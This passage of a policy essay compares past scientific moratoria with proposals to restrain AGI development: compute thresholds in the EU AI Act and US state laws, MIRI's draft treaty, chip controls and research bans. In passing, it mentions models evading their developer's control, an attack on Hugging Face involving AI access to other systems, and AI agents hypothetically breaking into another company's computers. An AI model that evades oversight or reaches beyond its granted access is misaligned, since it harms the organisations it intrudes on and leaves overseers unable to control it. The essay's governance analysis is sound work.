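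Scientists also disagree about where to stop. Nearly everyone can agree not to build a mirror bacterium, but a mirror ribosome, which would make mirror proteins, would help produce medicines and also bring mirror life closer. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert, told Ireland that he would rather nobody made one, but could accept it if the makers never put it in a cell. Researchers with no interest in mirror life are also learning to build ordinary cells from scratch, and their methods could one day work for mirror cells. Similarly, researchers who test learning algorithms on toy models could develop methods that later help others build AGI. A promise not to take the last step is clear, but much of the difficult work may be published before anyone reaches that step.

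A few biologists think the warning is premature. Andrew Ellington, who develops synthetic organisms, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that a mirror bacterium would compete badly and probably not survive well. AAI (2025), the American Association of Immunologists, reports a complaint that the warning neglected the immune system's ability to respond and the many drugs available. Fady wants laboratories to test whether immune systems recognise mirror molecules, which doesn't require making a mirror organism. Such tests could settle part of the argument, but only a living mirror bacterium would show whether it spreads. AI safety researchers have much the same problem when they study weak models and try to predict what a stronger one will do.

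### Amateur biologists write their own rules

Around 2008, hobbyists began doing biology in garages and community laboratories, and some people feared that one of them would make a dangerous germ. Similar fears had already led to a failed prosecution. In 2004 the FBI investigated Steve Kurtz, an art professor in Buffalo, after emergency workers found laboratory equipment in his home. The bacteria he kept for his art were harmless. Prosecutors dropped the bioterrorism theory but charged him with fraud over how he had obtained the bacteria, and a judge dismissed the case four years later.

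Amateur biologists and officials later tried cooperation. In 2011 groups of hobbyists in Europe and North America wrote short codes of conduct that committed them to safety, openness and peaceful purposes. Community laboratories such as Genspace in New York trained and supervised beginners and used only low-risk organisms. The FBI sent agents to talk to hobbyists and invited them to meetings, partly so that the hobbyists would know whom to call if they noticed something worrying.

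This approach is attractive because a hobbyist is more likely to ask for help if he expects to get it than if he expects a raid. He also has colleagues who can see what he is doing. A person working alone on AI has no such colleagues and can't expect help, and he has little reason to describe his results on a forum that mocks him as a crank.

Nobody can enforce the codes against someone who never visits a community laboratory, and in 2017 the biohacker Josiah Zayner publicly injected himself with a gene-editing treatment he had made. He mainly endangered himself, but his audience could copy him. We also can't tell whether the codes prevented a disaster, since most amateurs couldn't have caused one. The codes suggest that hobbyists will accept reasonable rules, but they are weaker evidence that rules will stop a determined person.

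Suppliers provide another safeguard. Amateur biologists usually have to buy synthetic DNA, and companies can check orders for dangerous sequences. In 2024 the American government set out a common process for these checks. A company that rents out AI chips could also ask customers about unusually large jobs, without questioning anyone else. But suppliers can't check someone who has already downloaded a model and runs it on their own computer.

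### When restraint lasts

| Case | Who asked? | Who could break it? | How long did it last? | What ended or enforced it? | Were amateurs involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Szilard and friends | Any leading nuclear laboratory | A few weeks | Joliot's refusal | No |
| Fission, 1940 | Breit and colleagues | American physicists | Into the war, when the government took over | Journal editors | No |
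| Recombinant DNA | Berg and colleagues | Molecular biologists | About seven months | Agreed safety rules | No |
| Bird flu | The researchers themselves | A few specialised laboratories | About a year | The researchers ended it, and funders later set rules | No |
| Horsepox | No organised request | Any capable team | No pause | One team went ahead | No |
| Mirror life | 38 scientists | Laboratories with large budgets, possibly more later | Nearly two years so far | Funders refuse support | No |
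| Amateur biology | Hobbyists themselves | Any hobbyist | Codes since 2011 | Community laboratories and reputation | Yes |

Restraint is easier when few groups can break it. Suppose that each group able to do some dangerous work has a 2% chance of starting it in any year. With five groups, the chance that all hold back for ten years is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With fifty groups, it is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 24,000. A handful of companies run the most expensive AI projects, so few groups can attempt AGI as long as it needs enormous amounts of computation. That would change if Byrnes is right and somebody publishes a method that works on a gaming graphics card.

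Agreement about the danger also helps, especially when it includes people who wanted to do the work. Adamala's change of mind is more persuasive than a warning from someone who never cared about mirror cells. Some AI researchers, such as Hinton, have changed their minds too, but experts still disagree enormously about the risk. Even agreement wouldn't be enough. Amodei takes the danger seriously and still runs a company that builds the most advanced models, because he expects others to build them if he doesn't. Joliot reasoned similarly about publishing.

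AGI differs most from these cases in its commercial reward. In 1974 hardly anyone was making money from recombinant DNA, and Genentech, the first company founded to exploit it, opened after the moratorium had ended. Flu researchers gave up a year of papers, and nobody has found a good way to profit from mirror bacteria. An AI company that stopped would lose customers, investors and perhaps its best staff to a rival within months. This seems to me a stronger reason for pessimism than any difference in how responsible biologists and programmers are.

 

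People are also more likely to keep a promise when others would notice them breaking it. Scientists usually publish their work to get credit, so a biologist who ignored the 1974 moratorium would have had trouble benefiting from the work without revealing the violation. But AI companies can profit from a model without explaining how they made it. Outsiders can't easily tell what a company is training, and a hobbyist's experiments are almost invisible.

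The more durable cases also depended on someone controlling something researchers needed. Breit controlled publication in journals, and the NIH controlled grants. Appeals to conscience held people back long enough to put those controls in place, but Szilard's appeal failed when he had little except argument. Control over journals and public grants wouldn't do much to restrain AI companies, which can publish on their own websites and raise money from investors. The nearest equivalents are chips, cloud computing and investment, but the firms that provide them mostly profit when AI companies grow.

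Finally, holding back is easier when people can get most of what they want in a safer way. Drug researchers can use mirror molecules without making mirror life, and hobbyists can learn genetics on harmless bacteria. AI has partial substitutes too. A hospital can find tumours on scans with a program that does only that, and a student can study deception in a small model. But these substitutes are least useful to the people most likely to build AGI, because they want a single system that can do almost any job.

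## What do laws and proposed treaties ask of small developers?

No government has banned attempts to build AGI. Lawmakers in the European Union and three American states have written rules for the companies that train the largest models, but those rules require almost nothing of anyone else. Some proposed treaties would limit even what one person can train at home.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer of such a model counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

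Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers misalignment as well as misuse, because it includes models that evade their developer's control.

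A developer that crosses only the first threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this duty with the EU's system of reporting directly to regulators. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

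SB 53 imposes no duties on someone who uses fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. A hobbyist who downloads an enormous model and retrains it a little also seems to be exempt, because a "frontier developer" must have used, or intend to use, that much computing power itself.

The legislators wrote in the law that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also warned that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, which may require another law. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. In effect, the legislators decided that premise 4, that an independent attempt has a real chance of success, does not currently hold for small builders.

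New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in all three state laws as nearly identical. Illinois requires more of large developers than the other states do. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), they must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 and give employees an anonymous way to report problems. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

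OpenAI has endorsed this approach as the basis for a national standard. A law that exempts small developers would be a poor way to burden them, though people often suspect large AI companies of wanting regulation for that purpose.

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission can also put a model trained with less compute in this category. Its guidelines count a model as general-purpose from roughly 10²³ FLOP. Developers of models between the two thresholds mainly have to document them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Someone who modifies another developer's model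 generally takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

| Law | Where the heaviest duties begin | What someone below that point must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model and its training data above about 10²³ FLOP |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Publish basic facts and report incidents above 10²⁶ operations, otherwise nothing |
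| New York, RAISE Act | Nearly the same as California | Nearly the same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Nearly the same as California, with audits from 2028 | Nearly the same as California |

The hobbyist with eight H100s gets about 2.5 × 10²² FLOP in 90 days. That is 1/4,000 of the American threshold, 1/400 of the main European one, and a quarter of the amount at which the EU counts a model as general-purpose. He still has to obey laws about how he uses the model. The EU forbids some uses of AI, such as social scoring, whoever built the system.

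Revenue is an odd measure of danger, because a company can afford to train a very large model before it has any. At the price the hobbyist pays for his chips, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $200 million, and several start-ups have raised far more than that before selling anything. In America such a company would have only the lighter duties, even if it openly intended to build AGI before anyone knew how to make it safe. The state laws also don't require companies of any size to get permission before training a model.

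### How many chips may someone keep at home?

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a much lower limit in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would make it illegal to keep more than eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without international monitoring. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much computing power is safe. The hobbyist would be just inside the limit.

Governance researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, have worked out what a full agreement might look like. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China, with these limits:

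- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10²² FLOP needs approval, and inspectors may monitor the training.
- Anyone with computing power greater than that of 16 H100s must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility.

Several models that people can already download used more training compute than the first limit allows. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A start-up that spent $5 million on computing could train a model with roughly 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The agreement would forbid this, although SB 53 would require nothing of the start-up.

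Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly to spare hobbyists. Few individuals own that many, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They estimate that 16 chips would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The hobbyist could therefore keep his eight chips, but he would need approval to train for more than about 36 days. He would have to hand over his code and data in advance and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve the training in writing and be there in person, even if he kept the chips at home. If he went ahead without approval, he would be presumed to be trying to create superintelligence.

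Most hobby projects are far too small for any of this. Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token, or word fragment, of text. Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens would take

6 × 70 billion × 10 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

which is more than 2,000 times below the approval threshold. People could also continue to run models they had already downloaded, because Scher and colleagues don't think anyone could stop them.

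Aguirre wants to cap running AI as well as training it. This would close a gap in MIRI's draft, since a cap on training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. He suggests building security features into the chips, like those in modern phones, and matching the rules to the risk. Developers of weak or specialised systems would have fewer duties, and the law could shield them from the strict liability he wants for the most dangerous systems.

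These proposals borrow heavily from arms control. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) took some of its principles from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled their preamble on that treaty's, but they want a stricter agreement. The nuclear treaty has survived several countries building bombs outside it, while they believe a single superintelligence could kill everyone.

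### Treating chips like enriched uranium

Another proposal relies less on a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect powerful countries to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any project that might produce a dominant or uncontrolled AI, a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

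Sabotage might deter a government with a huge data centre, but it won't deter a terrorist whose computers nobody can find. For terrorists and small pariah states, Hendrycks and colleagues propose a non-proliferation policy that would "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence identifying the chips and the buyer, and would usually need to record any later transfer. Inspectors, helped by tamper-evident cameras, would check that the chips were in their recorded locations. They would also confirm that broken or obsolete chips had been destroyed, to prevent secret resale.

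Chips also allow controls that uranium doesn't. A manufacturer could program a chip to estimate its location from signal delays and shut down in a country where it isn't allowed. The manufacturer could also make the chip require regular authorisation, or let it connect only to approved chips. Of these controls, the limit on connections would matter most to independent builders, because it would stop a group of them from secretly combining their machines.

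Hendrycks and colleagues also want companies to guard their model weights and research ideas against theft, and to check the identity of customers who want access to dangerous abilities. They propose an international agreement that would forbid anyone to publish the weights of a model with an expert virologist's skills.

The plan is mainly a defence against misuse. A well-meaning hobbyist who might build a misaligned system isn't a rogue actor in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense, but a limit on chips would restrain careless people as well as malicious ones.

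Hendrycks and colleagues defend their focus on chips by citing a correlation above 95% between training compute and performance on standard tests. The correlation is good evidence that more compute produces a better model, but it doesn't show that a dangerous model will always need as much compute as it does today. The amount needed keeps falling, unlike the amount of uranium needed for a bomb.

Scher and colleagues use the estimate that the computation needed falls three-fold each year. To keep the same protection, governments would have to reduce the limit of 16 H100s to about five after one year and to a fifth of a single H100, about the computing power of a good gaming graphics card, after four. At the six-fold rate in another estimate, the limit would have to fall that far in about two and a half years. A single discovery could also use up much of the safety margin at once. Scher and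 colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

The state laws have the same weakness. At the six-fold rate, the hobbyist could in less than five years train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ operations today, without having any obligations under California's law. Legislators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would make the law apply to many more people. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try.

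Chip limits may still be worth having if people use the delay well. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that non-proliferation won't prevent misuse forever, but they hope it will give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment against engineered diseases. A few years would help with that. Scher and colleagues want a pause that could last decades, which chip limits alone can't provide.

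### Can a government forbid an idea?

Scher and colleagues therefore propose to restrict research too, although they call this "controversial and normally a bad idea". Their agreement would restrict research on methods that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the computation it needs, on ways of training across scattered machines, and on the design of better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis.

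These rules would affect small builders whose computers are well below every other limit. The 11% speed-up from Karpathy's autoresearch project may be too small to count as a dramatic reduction, but a long series of such gains would count. Scher and colleagues also list brain-inspired AI among the fields they might restrict later, so the agreement could eventually cover the toy-model researchers Byrnes worries about. Countries that joined would have to stop people from doing, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

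The closest precedent is a rule in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 that information about making nuclear weapons is secret unless the government decides otherwise. Such information is called "born secret" because nobody has to classify it first. The rule can apply even to a private citizen who works the information out alone, without ever seeing a secret document.

The government tried to enforce this in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons plants. He wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, partly to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. The government asked a federal court to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren disliked censoring the press but granted a temporary ban because he thought a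 mistake in the magazine's favour might lead to nuclear war.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeal court ruled, a Madison newspaper printed much of the same information in a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

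The attempt to keep the information secret lasted about six months and ended because of an amateur. It may have been counterproductive, since suing the magazine suggested that Morland was broadly right. Nobody is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with his help, but a builder would also have needed a working fission bomb to set it off, which requires plutonium or enriched uranium. An AGI method that ran on a gaming card would have no second barrier like this, so one leak could be enough for someone to build an AGI.

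American courts would probably be hostile to a general ban on publishing AI research. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the constitution's protection of free speech extends to computer source code. A government might persuade a judge to make an exception for one specific set of instructions for causing a catastrophe. It would have much more trouble justifying a rule against making AI more efficient, because the rule would cover a large part of ordinary computer science. A ban on large training runs is easier to defend, since it restricts what people do with machines and leaves them free to discuss it.

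Governments can restrict research without censoring everybody. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with funding and publication, and mention the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets American agencies forbid an inventor to disclose an invention described in a patent application. But these powers work mainly on people who want a grant or a patent, so they are unlikely to stop a hobbyist who wants neither and posts code online under a false name.

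The difficulty of enforcing a ban would depend on how many people could contribute to the banned work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and report a common belief that only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Governments might be able to interview that many people and track where they work. But millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. If ten million people could contribute and a ban deterred 99.9% of them, 10,000 would remain.

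Those 10,000 would work more slowly because they would find it hard to get jobs, discuss their results or read anyone else's. Scher and colleagues expect most researchers to obey the law and stay employed, which seems right, so a ban would probably slow the field a great deal. It would work best on people at large companies, who have the most to lose. A few researchers with ordinary computers would be the hardest to catch, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such work is difficult to detect.

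The other objection is that a government could abuse these powers, since officials who are allowed to question scientists and decide which ideas are too dangerous could use that authority against critics. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave superintelligence under the control of one to ten people. That is a serious answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but others would be accepting surveillance and censorship to prevent something they don't expect soon.

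### What governments have agreed to

The American federal government has chosen to rely on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

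IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes the accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as a single page with no enforceable federal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding. Independent developers are not signatories, so they have made no commitments under it.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that each company agreed that by 31 December it would form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how it planned to monitor models for unexpected access to other systems, which is what happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Minimum standards for these controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by then. The companies will coordinate through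 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*. These commitments are more specific than those on the original page, but the accord sets no legal penalty for missing a date.

Trump also signed an executive order on 29 September directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official correspondence. His science adviser had 60 days to propose a legal definition. Because this usage applies the term even to email spam filters, anyone drafting a ban on superintelligence in the United States will now have to define the word with particular care.

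The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on superintelligence and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Official talks on AI, last held in 2024, had resumed only in May, according to IANS. Under MIRI's much more demanding agreement, each country would have to admit the other's inspectors to its data centres, and either could veto changes to the rules. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for such an agreement didn't exist.

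An incident channel could still be useful. If agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company's computers, a quick call between governments might prevent retaliation while the laboratory found out what had happened.
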